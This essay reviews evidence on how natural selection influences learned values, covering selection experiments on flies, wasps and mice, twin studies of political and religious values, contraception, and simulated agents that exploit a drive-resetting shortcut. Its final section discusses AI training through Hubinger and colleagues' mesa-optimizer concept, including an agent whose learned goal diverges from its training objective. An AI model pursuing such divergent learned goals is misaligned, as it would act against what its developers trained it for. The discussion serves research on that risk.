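Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected flies for learning ability in general for 51 generations. Kawecki describes the method in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. In each generation the flies could lay eggs on jelly made with orange or pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the two contained bitter quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Later the flies got fresh dishes of both without quinine, and the researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid on the kind that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter fruit between generations, so a fixed liking for orange or pineapple was no help.

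At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations clearly learned. The selected flies needed less experience to learn than unselected flies, and they still avoided the formerly bitter fruit after a three-hour gap, whereas unselected flies had mostly forgotten after one hour. They were also better at learning that a smell preceded a violent shaking, even though learning this had never benefited any fly during the selection.

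Selection for better learning also shortened the flies' lives, by 15 percent in females and 10 percent in males compared with unselected flies. When larvae of each group competed separately with a standard strain for very little food, unselected flies made up about 80 percent of the survivors, and selected flies about 55 percent. Flies selected for long life, or for growth on poor food, learned badly. These drawbacks may explain why wild flies had not already become better learners.

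Selection has also improved learning in *Nasonia*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. Liefting, Hoedjes and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for associative learning of color stimuli reveals correlated evolution*, let females find a host on blue or yellow paper, and the next day put them in a tube with a blue end and a yellow end. In four selected lines, only wasps that went to the right color could breed. The score was

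$$PI = (p_{\text{yellow}} - 50) + (p_{\text{blue}} - 50)$$

where $p_{\text{yellow}}$ and $p_{\text{blue}}$ are the percentages that chose correctly after training on each color. If 60 percent of the yellow-trained wasps and 65 percent of the blue-trained ones were right, for example, the score would be 25.

Over ten generations, the selected lines gained about one point per generation on the control lines, a modest gain on a scale that goes up to 100. The trend was statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for differences in test conditions between generations. The follow-up tests are more convincing. Selected females scored about 7 points higher than controls when they had to learn a smell instead of a color. Males from the selected lines, whose learning had never been tested for selection, scored 21 points higher when the reward was a chance to mate. The wasps' untrained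 preference for blue stayed the same throughout, so they had not simply become fonder of one color.

*Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) compared the DNA of these lines and found 118 variants, in 51 regions of the genome, that had shifted consistently in frequency. Many probably shifted only because they were close to useful variants. Still, the pattern suggests that selection improved learning through small changes in many genes.

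Not every attempt has worked. Kolss and Kawecki failed to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell linked to shaking, and *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reported a similar result with smells in a maze.

### Small numbers with large effects

The settings of a learning rule can affect which concepts and associations an animal learns, although a better memory isn't itself a value. Lotem and Halpern argue that selection acts on the brain mainly by tuning such settings and what the animal attends to. In their model, no gene directly specifies the network of associations an animal builds.

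They give an example in which a memory gains 1 unit of strength whenever the animal meets something, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. If the animal meets the thing every five minutes, the memory becomes permanent after about half an hour. If it meets the thing once an hour, the memory fades before each new encounter and never becomes permanent. But if a mutation reduces the loss to 0.01 units a minute, the memory of the hourly encounters grows by a net 0.4 units an hour and becomes permanent on the ninth encounter, after eight hours.

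The mutation contains no information about the event, and it would also preserve many coincidences, which may be a serious drawback. In an environment where rare events matter, though, it could spread and change what every member of the species knows. An animal can only come to value something it can remember and recognize, so this is a fairly imprecise way for selection to influence values without changing reward.

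### Selecting for a taste in fruit

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, came closer to the question of values by selecting for what flies preferred. They used the same orange and pineapple jelly, but instead of alternating the rewarded fruit, they always bred some populations from eggs laid on orange and others from eggs laid on pineapple. Half the populations in each group also had a chance to learn, because the other fruit was bitter for the first three hours.

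The experiment lasted 47 generations, although an insecticide accident at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the 39 remaining lines. The flies' untrained preferences evolved. The opportunity to learn slowed this evolution when the right fruit was orange and sped it up when the right fruit was pineapple.

Kawecki's explanation depends on the original flies' mild preference for orange, on which they laid about 57 percent of their eggs. In a population selected for pineapple, two flies might lay 35 and 45 percent of their eggs on pineapple without learning, so the second would leave 1.29 times as many offspring as the first. If the first firmly prefers orange and learns little, while the second is nearly undecided and learns a lot, experience might raise their figures to 38 and 60 percent. The second would then leave 1.58 times as many offspring, so learning would have strengthened selection on the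 inherited preference. In a population selected for orange, two flies might start at 55 and 65 percent and both reach about 80 percent after learning, which would leave hardly any difference for selection to act on.

Kawecki calls this a hypothesis, and the experiment fits poorly with Kawecki's suggestion that a fly with a strong liking for the worse food would rarely discover that the other was better. The worse food was bitter, so a fly that went straight to it would have found out at once. It is more plausible that a strong liking is hard to overcome with one bad experience.

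An animal that can learn the right preference from experience has less need of the right genes, and this weakened selection in the orange populations. But learning strengthened selection in the pineapple populations. It didn't stop selection in either case, so the result counts against the objection that learning reliably shields values from selection.

These preferences concern two smells and are much simpler than caring about a friend, and even simple preferences don't always respond to selection. *When Choice Makes Sense* mentions an attempt to breed flies that preferred warm or cool places for their eggs, which had failed after eight generations. Another attempt, with grape and quince, also produced no change. In 2015, Burnham and colleagues proposed that economists try to create a new "good" by linking a smell, color or temperature to higher fitness for many generations and checking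 whether the animals come to want it. They suggested testing the evolved animals on unfamiliar levels of the good to see whether the animals liked a particular amount or simply more.

### Mice that want to run

The best evidence on motivation comes from mice that Theodore Garland's laboratory bred for how much they chose to run. The researchers started with 224 mice from a genetically varied stock and set up four High Runner lines and four control lines. Each young adult had free access to a wheel for six days, and the researchers counted the turns on the last two, when the wheel was no longer new to the mice. In the High Runner lines, they bred from the male and female that ran most in each of about ten litters (*Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, 2026). In the control lines, they chose breeders without regard to running.

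High Runner mice came to run about three times as far per day as control mice. Running then stopped increasing, although selection continued. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* describes an attempt to get past this limit by crossing lines. According to the Garland lab, the experiment reached 114 generations before Garland ended it in December 2025. The lab has frozen embryos and sperm from all eight lines.

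The mice might run more because they are physically fitter or because they want to run more. Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005), in *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, concluded that the main changes were in the brain, not in the capacity for exercise. The brains of the High Runner mice were consistent with a strong motivation for exercise as a natural reward, but they also resembled the brains of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some of the increase in running could therefore be general restlessness.

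Running seems to be a reward for rodents. *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running* (2025) cites experiments in which rodents came to prefer places where they had run, learned to press levers to get to a wheel, and in one case worked harder for a wheel than for tasty food. Dopamine is probably involved. *Regulation of Voluntary Physical Activity Behavior* (2022) reports that drugs acting on one family of dopamine receptors reduced running in highly active mice but not in inactive ones. Both a drug that stimulates these receptors and one that blocks them had this effect, so the active mice don't simply have too much or too little dopamine activity.

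No gene could specify the wheel, just as none could specify the lever that the salt-starved rats came to want, so each mouse has to discover the wheel and learn that it is worth going back to. Selection apparently made running more rewarding, which led the mice to like the wheel more. The imaginary gene variant that made fruit taste better worked in much the same way, except that Garland's team chose which mice bred.

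The mice apparently have not suffered the kind of disadvantage that the flies did, since the 2026 paper found no reduction in lifespan or in lifetime reproduction when pairs stayed together long term. However, these mice had unlimited food. A wild mouse that spent its nights running for pleasure would use energy it might need and encounter more predators, such as owls.

### How twin studies work

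Researchers can't run breeding experiments on people, so they study differences that already exist. Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

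In the simplest model, the variation in a trait has three parts. $A$ is the part that goes with genes, $C$ the part that goes with the home and anything else the twins share, and $E$ everything else, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins are then

$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$A = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

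In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005) asked male twins with an average age of 33 how religious they were. The correlation was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. The formula gives 0.40 for $A$ and 0.22 for $C$, while a fuller statistical model gave 0.44 and 0.18.

The method relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the surroundings that affect the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If friends and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their values more alike, the formula will overestimate the influence of genes. The second is that parents pair up at random. Churchgoers often marry churchgoers, and conservatives often marry conservatives, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants. This shrinks the difference between the two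 kinds of twins, so the formula underestimates the influence of genes.

### Politics, religion and morals

*Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) analyzed the views of American twins on 28 topics, such as school prayer. The table shows its results beside those of Koenig and colleagues, who also asked the men in their study how religious they had been growing up.

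| Trait | Genes | Shared home | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism on 28 political topics | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Which political party a person identifies with | 14% | 41% | 45% |
| Religiousness when growing up, as recalled | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness at about 33 | 44% | 18% | 38% |

When Alford and colleagues corrected for the similarity between spouses, the genetic share of the variation in conservatism rose to 53 percent and the share from the home fell to 11 percent. A child can easily adopt the parents' party identification, but whether harsh punishments or unfamiliar customs feel right seems to depend more on the child.

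In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2023) combined two twin samples totaling 2,020 people. They estimated a heritability of 49 percent for a general concern with harm and fairness, and 66 percent for a concern with loyalty, authority and purity. These estimates are for broad factors inferred from many answers, which removes much of the measurement error. Heritabilities for single questions are usually lower.

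None of this is unusual for a human trait. Geoffrey Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, in which the average heritability was 49 percent. He also cites an analysis of 476 estimates from many animal species, in which the average for behavior was 24 percent.

Comparing siblings provides a check that doesn't rely on twins. Researchers can add up the many genetic variants associated with a trait into a score for each person. In the general population, such a score may predict the trait partly because of the family environment. For example, parents with variants that favor long schooling pass them on and also tend to have more books in the house. But chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child gets, so differences between siblings' scores don't have this problem.

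Comparing siblings matters a good deal for some traits. In *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias*, Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) used data from 178,086 siblings and found smaller genetic effects within families than in the general population for traits including education, cognitive ability and smoking. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) studied more than 300 families and found that siblings with higher genetic scores for education and cognitive performance tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian.

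That last result supports a genetic influence on political values, but the scores were for schooling and thinking, not politics. The genetic variants probably affect opinions through years of classes, books and acquaintances. In a country where universities taught deference to authority, the same variants might make people more authoritarian.

### Why heritability can rise with age

Genes explained little of how religious the men remembered being as children, but much more of how religious they were at 33. Memory may have distorted the first figure, but a review that Miller cites found the same pattern for intelligence, with a heritability of about 20 percent in infancy and 80 percent in adulthood. Miller takes this as evidence against Pope and Turner. He argues that heritability should fall as experience accumulates if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience shaped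 everything else.

That doesn't follow, because an innate reward acts every day of a person's life. Suppose people differ genetically in how rewarding they find company. Each year this adds a fixed amount $g$ to a person's taste for social life, while luck, such as a good party or a cruel classmate, adds an amount that is different and independent each year. After $t$ years the genetic contribution is $tg$, with variance $t^2V_g$. The lucky and unlucky years partly cancel out, so the variance due to luck is only $tV_e$. The heritability is therefore

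$$h^2 = \frac{t^2V_g}{t^2V_g + tV_e} = \frac{tV_g}{tV_g + V_e}$$

If luck has nine times the variance of the genetic push in any one year, heritability is 10 percent after one year, 50 percent after nine and 69 percent after twenty. Everyone in this example learned their taste for company from scratch, and genes only set the strength of one reward.

The effect should strengthen as people become more independent. A girl who finds crowds tiring may spend every weekend at family gatherings because her parents take her. At 25 she can choose a quiet flat and two close friends, and learn to love that life. This fits Byrnes's view well, since a reward function can keep influencing people long after their parents stop.

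The example is too simple for many traits, because some experiences have lasting effects and others are forgotten. In another analysis that Miller cites, the heritability of personality falls slightly over life instead of rising. But the calculation still shows that rising heritability is compatible with learning from scratch, so the rise can't count as evidence against such learning.

### A ratio of variances

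In symbols, heritability is

$$h^2 = \frac{V_A}{V_P}$$

where $V_P$ is the variance of the trait in a population and $V_A$ the part of it that goes with the added effects of gene variants. Animal breeders use it to predict how fast a trait will change. If the parents of the next generation average $S$ above the population mean, their offspring should average $h^2S$ above it. If the parents averaged 10 points above the mean on a scale of religiousness with a heritability of 0.44, and the surroundings stayed the same, their children would average 4.4 points above it.

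Heritable values can therefore respond to selection, whether or not selection is acting on them in people today. This refutes the strongest form of the objection, that selection cannot influence learned values at all. But we can't tell from a value's heritability whether selection shaped it in the past, and people who cite twin studies in this debate often overlook this.

A trait can be heritable without being an adaptation. Miller co-wrote a twin study on the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones, which are too recent for selection to have built an appetite for texting. Presumably genes affect traits such as sociability and impatience, and these affect how much people text. The heritability of religiousness or conservatism could arise in the same way, as a by-product of variation in traits that have little to do with religion or politics.

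An adaptation can also have no heritability. Genes build hands with five fingers, but most of the people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation. The earlier example of the fruit variant shows how selection itself can bring this about. Of carriers, 80 percent learn to prefer the fruit, compared with 30 percent of others. If $p$ is the share of carriers and $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$ the share of adults with the preference, then the part of the variation that goes with the variant is

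$$\frac{0.25\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

| Carriers | Adults who have learned to prefer the fruit | Heritability of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 10% |
| 52.3% | 56.1% | 25% |
| 90.7% | 75.4% | 11% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% |

The heritability of the preference rises while the variant is spreading and drops to zero once everybody has it. At that point selection has made the preference as common as it can, but a twin study would find no genetic influence on it. Likewise, if evolution gave nearly all people much the same disposition to love their children, twin studies will reveal little about it. They are best at detecting genetic influences on differences between people, and selection may have acted most strongly on the values that people share.

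### What the two sides take heritability to prove

Miller thinks the twin evidence directly refutes shard theory's assumption that most brain circuits start out random. He stresses that even abstract political and religious values are heritable, that many heritable values appear only at puberty or later, and that brain scans show genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex. These facts would be hard to explain with any theory in which genes supply a few rewards at birth and culture determines the rest of a person's values.

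Pope's starting guess of half genes and half environment for any behavioral trait is almost exactly the average in the twin studies. Turner claims that genes have no direct access to learned concepts. This claim is entirely about mechanisms, and a heritability of 0.44 for religiousness doesn't show how genes exert their influence. Miller concedes the general point when he writes that behavior genetics explains statistical variation in traits, not the mechanisms by which they develop.

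The brain scans don't settle the matter either. They show that genes affect the large-scale connections between regions, which Pope and Turner accept, but they don't show the fine connections inside a patch of cortex, where the initial randomness is supposed to be. Most are also scans of people whose brains have been learning for years, so genes could have affected the wiring by influencing what those people learned. For example, a person with an inherited love of music will end up with a musician's wiring.

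Byrnes can accept all of Miller's figures without giving up learning from scratch, since people's innate drives can differ in strength and their learning rules can have different settings. He would expect a trait such as a liking for company to be heritable, because people start with slightly different rewards and spend decades finding out what they enjoy. Miller's evidence does rule out a version of the theory in which everyone has identical drives, but Byrnes doesn't claim that they do.

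How genes influence values may be more informative than how much they do. According to Miller, a typical human trait depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and each variant affects many traits. Indirect control would produce this pattern, because a small change in a reward or a learning rate will alter many of a person's attitudes at once. The pattern doesn't prove that control is indirect, since height has much the same pattern and isn't learned. A common variant that affected only one learned value would be much harder for Turner to explain, and the large genetic surveys have not found one.

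## How far learned values depart from fitness

The drive to run that Garland's mice evolved did them little harm in the laboratory, but it could get a wild mouse killed. Selection fits a drive to the conditions under which the animals evolve, so the values an animal learns through that drive serve its fitness only while those conditions roughly hold.

### Carrying out old adaptations

The remark that organisms are adaptation-executers comes from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992). Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how well that mechanism matched people's need for salt and the salt available to them during the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which much of human evolution took place. They think it is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

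They accept that some of these mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they doubt that any computational system could have a goal like leaving as many offspring as possible. That seems too strong, since a person who has read about inclusive fitness can decide to pursue it, even if they do it badly. But hardly anyone does, which is enough for their argument.

Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social behavior within a species might all follow from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". If people followed this rule, they would adjust to new conditions and go on rearing as many children as they could. But if they carry out old adaptations instead, they would go on seeking sweetness, sex and company in the new conditions, regardless of how many children they had as a result.

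### Contraception and sperm banks

Contraception, which AI researchers often cite as a warning about training, comes close to testing how far learned values depart from fitness. For most of human history, a desire for sex and a tendency to care for the resulting babies were enough to produce descendants. Contraceptives let people have sex without having babies, yet people who use them want sex as much as ever.

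Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, looked for a trade-off between how many children people have and how many children each of those children goes on to have. They found none in UK Biobank, a large British health database. People whose parents had many children had slightly more children themselves, with a correlation of 0.1. This is evidence against one possible defense of Dunbar's rule, that a small family may be a good strategy because two well-educated children might leave more grandchildren than six poor ones.

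Wealth is a similar case. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, describe a collection of about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After the Industrial Revolution, people with higher incomes generally had fewer children. A man who worked hard to get rich in 1650 probably gained descendants by it, while a man who worked just as hard in 1950 probably didn't.

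Sperm donation is an even clearer case, because it takes so little effort. A donor could have ten children whom other people raise. If men wanted descendants above all, they would compete to donate, and sperm banks could charge donors instead of paying them. Women's reluctance to donate eggs is weaker evidence, because egg donation requires hormone injections and a minor operation. Still, many women willingly go through pregnancy, which is much harder on the body.

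Most people know ways to leave more descendants, such as sperm donation for men, and choose not to use them. This is good evidence that most people do not have fitness as a goal, but poor evidence about whether selection shaped what they do want. Sperm banks did not exist in ancestral environments, so selection could not act on differences in men's eagerness to donate. Donation also provides none of the cues that innate circuits could use, such as the baby's cry or face. Many people who feel nothing about donating are overwhelmed when they first hold their own newborn, as we would expect if selection acted through such cues.

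People's departure from fitness is also easy to exaggerate. According to *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research*, childlessness in the United States rose from 10 percent in the 1970s to 15 percent, so most Americans still have at least one child, although they could easily avoid having children.

### Searching for drives, then adding a shortcut

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution without contraceptives, but they can run a rough equivalent with simulated agents. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for innate drives that would help agents learn, much as Singh and colleagues had done. Metoyer then added something to the agents' world that had been absent during the search.

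The agents lived in small grids of rooms, doors and keys. In a task called DoorKey, for example, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had four drives, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. Every drive started at 0.5, fell when its event occurred, and in some cases slowly built up again, like hunger. The reward was the fall in the total drive from one step to the next:

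$$r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}), \qquad V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

Here $h_k$ is the level of drive $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The agent also got an ordinary reward for completing the task.

The search set twelve numbers: the weight of each drive, how much its event relieved it, and how fast it refilled. Metoyer tried 240 sets, half of them random and half from an algorithm that proposes candidates close to earlier successes. New agents learned two tasks from scratch with each set, in 1,440 training runs altogether. The score was the average success rate over all of training, so an agent had to learn quickly to score well.

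Metoyer retested the best candidates and chose a winner from each half, then used each winner to train 20 new agents per task. The search had not used the third task, KeyCorridor.

| Reward, in addition to the reward for the task | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best drives from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
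| Best drives from the guided search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed drives | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The drives from the guided search helped a lot on the unseen task, though only 4 of the 20 agents mastered it. The hand-designed drives did better there, but Metoyer had specified which key and door mattered. As the optimal-reward experiments would roughly lead one to expect, a few simple drives can be useful well beyond the situations in which a search selected them.

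Metoyer then trained more agents on DoorKey with the winning drives from the guided search, and gave half of them a free action that set every drive to zero. Using this action at the start of an attempt gave a reward of about 0.64, whereas picking up the first object gave only about 0.16. The average score was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, lower than the score of agents with no drives. All 20 agents without the action mastered the task, but only 4 of the 20 with it did.

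Late in training, the agents reset their drives on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random among their seven actions. They had not become addicted to resetting. Resets probably caused trouble because they also removed the rewards that would have guided the agents. Three of the four drives never refilled during an attempt, so after a reset, picking up the key no longer relieved any drive. An agent would have earned more reward by resetting its drives once and then completing the task, but most never learned to do this.

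*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) had found the same problem with hand-designed drives. Only 2 of 80 agents mastered DoorKey with the reset action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer confirmed that on each of 200 layouts, some way of completing the task earned more than any way of failing it. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, every agent learned the task.

### What the shortcut has in common with modern life

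A reset is more like a drug than a contraceptive, because it changes the drive directly. But in all three cases, relieving a drive used to come with something useful, until a new option relieved the drive without it. The search could not make its drives resistant to the reset, because no candidate's score had ever depended on how it responded to one. Selection on ancestral humans likewise could not favor resistance to heroin. Chocolate is a milder example. The site Read the Sequences, which hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, describes human taste as adapted to near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit.

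The comparison with people has limits. Metoyer's agents learned from scratch with the reset already available, so they resemble people born after an invention, not adults whose values were settled when it arrived. The reset carried no penalty, and the earlier experiment suggests that even a small penalty can make a large difference. People who take real shortcuts lose money, health or their family's respect. Hunger and loneliness also come back, whereas most of the winning drives did not.

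The search also tried only 240 candidates, on two similar tasks, while ancestral humans faced many kinds of temptation over a very long time. Metoyer's search ended before the shortcut appeared, but natural selection continues, so if a shortcut leads people to have fewer children, gene variants that make it less tempting can spread. Metoyer tested the shortcut with only one reward found by search, on one task, and the earlier paper explicitly makes no claim about evolved rewards.

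### Treating means as ends

A better model of contraception comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They studied rewards that people write or that AI systems infer from people's choices, but the mathematics applies to any learner whose reward mixes an end with the means to it. They note that evolved rewards also mix the two, which may be why food and play are rewarding in themselves.

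Their example has three states. In the common state the true reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. The next state is a means to the end, and each step there costs 1. The learner can stay in it or move on to the final state, which pays a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy is always to move on, and the average true reward per step is then

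$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.97. Now suppose the learner's own reward is wrong in one respect, and gives +5 in the middle state instead of −1. This is still only a twentieth of the reward for the goal that the middle state leads to. But the learner collects about 1.03 of its own reward per step if it keeps moving on, and 5 if it stays in the middle state. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

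Marklund and his co-authors prove a more general version for this example. They define a state's value as the future reward it leads to, relative to the average, and consider learners whose reward $\hat r$ mixes the true reward $r$ with this value $V_*$:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only change the scale. No matter how small a minimum we set for the share $\beta$, the best policy for $\hat r$ gives a true reward of −1 when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

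Two features of the environment produce this result. The learner can rarely return to the high-reward state, and it can easily remain in a state that is valuable as a means but has a low reward of its own. Human reproduction has the first feature because births are rare for any one person. Contraception adds something like the second, because it lets a couple enjoy sex as often as they like without conceiving. Ancestral couples could not reliably do that, so rewarding sex itself was much safer then.

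The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. It also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for its reward. Singh's simulated animals often did better with a reward for opening boxes because they were too limited to find the best policy. People also have desires besides sex. Many want a child for its own sake, so they eventually stop using contraceptives.

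### Is selection still acting?

Selection today will partly determine whether this gap between values and fitness closes. It cannot explain the values people already have, but it is easier to measure than past selection. Few people in rich countries now die young, so the number of children a person has is a fairly good measure of fitness, according to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*.

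People's genes affect how many children they have. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* cites twin and family studies in which reproduction was 25 to 50 percent heritable, and others that found genetic influences on the desire for children. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) found 43 regions of the genome associated with number of children or childlessness in data from 785,604 people. Many of these regions relate to puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or menopause, so some of this selection acts on the body and has little to do with what people want.

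Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui looked at traits closer to values. They calculated 33 genetic scores for each of 409,629 British people, for traits such as schooling, depression and body mass. To measure selection, they fitted

$$w_i = \alpha + \beta z_i$$

where $w_i$ is a person's number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year, and $z_i$ is the person's score. The scores have a variance of 1, so $\beta$ equals the covariance of $w$ and $z$. This is the selection term in the Price equation, and it gives the expected change in the average score in one generation.

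After the researchers corrected for the kind of people who volunteer for such databases, 23 of the 33 scores showed clear selection. People whose scores predict more schooling, higher earnings or better health tended to have fewer children. The effects were small. Several average scores shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations over thirty years of births, which is comparable to a change of about 3.5 millimeters in men's height, and emigration may explain part of the shift. In Iceland, the average score for education fell by 0.010 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990, or about 0.03 in a thirty-year generation. Because such scores capture only part of the genetic influence, the full decline could be two or three times as fast.

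Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui prefer an economic explanation for why these genes lower fertility. A surgeon who takes a year off to look after a baby gives up far more pay than a shop assistant does, but can also more easily afford the child. The lost pay seems to have the larger effect at low incomes, while at higher incomes the two effects roughly cancel out. In the researchers' model, genes that made people want fewer children would have a stronger effect at higher incomes, but the observed effect was weaker. Schooling accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect. Selection is therefore acting on traits that happen to affect how many children people have in one particular economy.

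The direction of this selection has varied. Among women who had their first child relatively late, many of the effects were reversed. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that variants now associated with longer schooling became more common over thousands of years, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. The study can't show what effects those variants had in people who had no schools. Abdellaoui and his co-authors also report signs that richer people in some high-income countries are again having more children than poorer people. Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* quotes a comment that evolution requires something to happen consistently over many generations. None of these recent pressures has yet been consistent for that long.

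### Could low birth rates reverse themselves?

Selection may act more consistently on the desire for children itself. Before reliable contraception, a couple who liked sex but had no strong wish for children would probably have had several anyway, whereas now they may have none. Differences in how much people want children therefore probably affect fitness more than they used to, and if those differences are partly genetic, the desire should become more common.

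A simple model gives an idea of how quickly birth rates might recover. Suppose women have $\mu$ children on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Large families contribute more people to the next generation, so the average person in that generation has a mother with $\mu + \sigma^2/\mu$ children. If daughters inherit a share $t$ of their mothers' difference from the average, the new average rises by

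$$\Delta\mu = t\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

If the average number of children is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.3, when will the average pass 2.1, about the number needed to keep a population steady?

| Share inherited, $t$ | Rise in the first generation | Generation in which the average passes 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 children | 11th |
| 10% | 0.11 children | 6th |
| 25% | 0.26 children | 3rd |

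The middle row is close to the correlation of 0.1 that Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found between generations, which reflects upbringing as well as genes. The last row uses the bottom of the range from twin studies. At thirty years per generation, the recovery would take between 90 and 330 years.

The top of that table is probably more realistic than the bottom. Twin studies compare people of the same age, but a gene variant that led to large families in 1960 may not do so in 2060. The model also assumes that only inheritance changes the birth rate, which has never been true for nearly that long. It therefore shows only that selection could eventually reverse a low birth rate.

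### Genes and culture at different speeds

Culture can easily outweigh changes of this size. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favors women who have children early, yet women in Europe and the United States had their first child much later by the end of the twentieth century than a few decades before. Their genes had hardly changed in that time, unlike the length of their education, the work they could do and what they expected of their lives.

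Schooling is an even clearer example, because the two processes moved in opposite directions. Kári Stefánsson, one of the researchers who studied the Icelandic scores, pointed out in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had risen for decades despite selection against the variants associated with them. The genetic effect is small even on generous assumptions. Genetic scores explain 12 to 16 percent of the differences in education among Europeans, which means a correlation of about 0.37. If the average score fell by 0.05 standard deviations in a generation, education would fall by only

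$$0.37 \times 0.05 \approx 0.02$$

standard deviations. By comparison, suppose that the tendency to remain childless follows a bell curve, and that people beyond a certain point on it have no children. The rise in American childlessness from 10 to 15 percent then corresponds to a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, in roughly half a century. These are different traits, so the comparison is only rough, but the cultural change was several times faster.

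Culture can change values faster than selection can, mainly because cultural change doesn't require people to be born and die. A woman can decide at thirty that she wants a different life from her mother's, and her friends can copy her the following year. Even the imaginary fruit variant, with an unrealistically large advantage of 10 percent, took 47 generations to spread through most of its population. Selection may well be making people keener on having children, but rising housing costs could hide the effect for decades.

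## What the dispute implies for training AI

AI researchers argue about birth control because developers, like natural selection, build minds without designing them in detail. Selection kept traits that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who care about friends, food and music, and who use contraceptives. Training keeps changes that improve an AI system's score. If selection gave people goals of their own, training might also give AI systems goals of their own.

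### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network, and the network it finds may be an optimizer too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

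The network's objective need only agree with the training objective in the situations that come up during training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that learned to head for anything red would do perfectly in those mazes, but it would not head for blue doors. Once training ends, the reward no longer affects what the agent does.

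Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Selection produced human brains, which plan and search, but "humans tend not to place explicit value on evolution's objective". The researchers don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and they call it "an evocative analogy" in a footnote.

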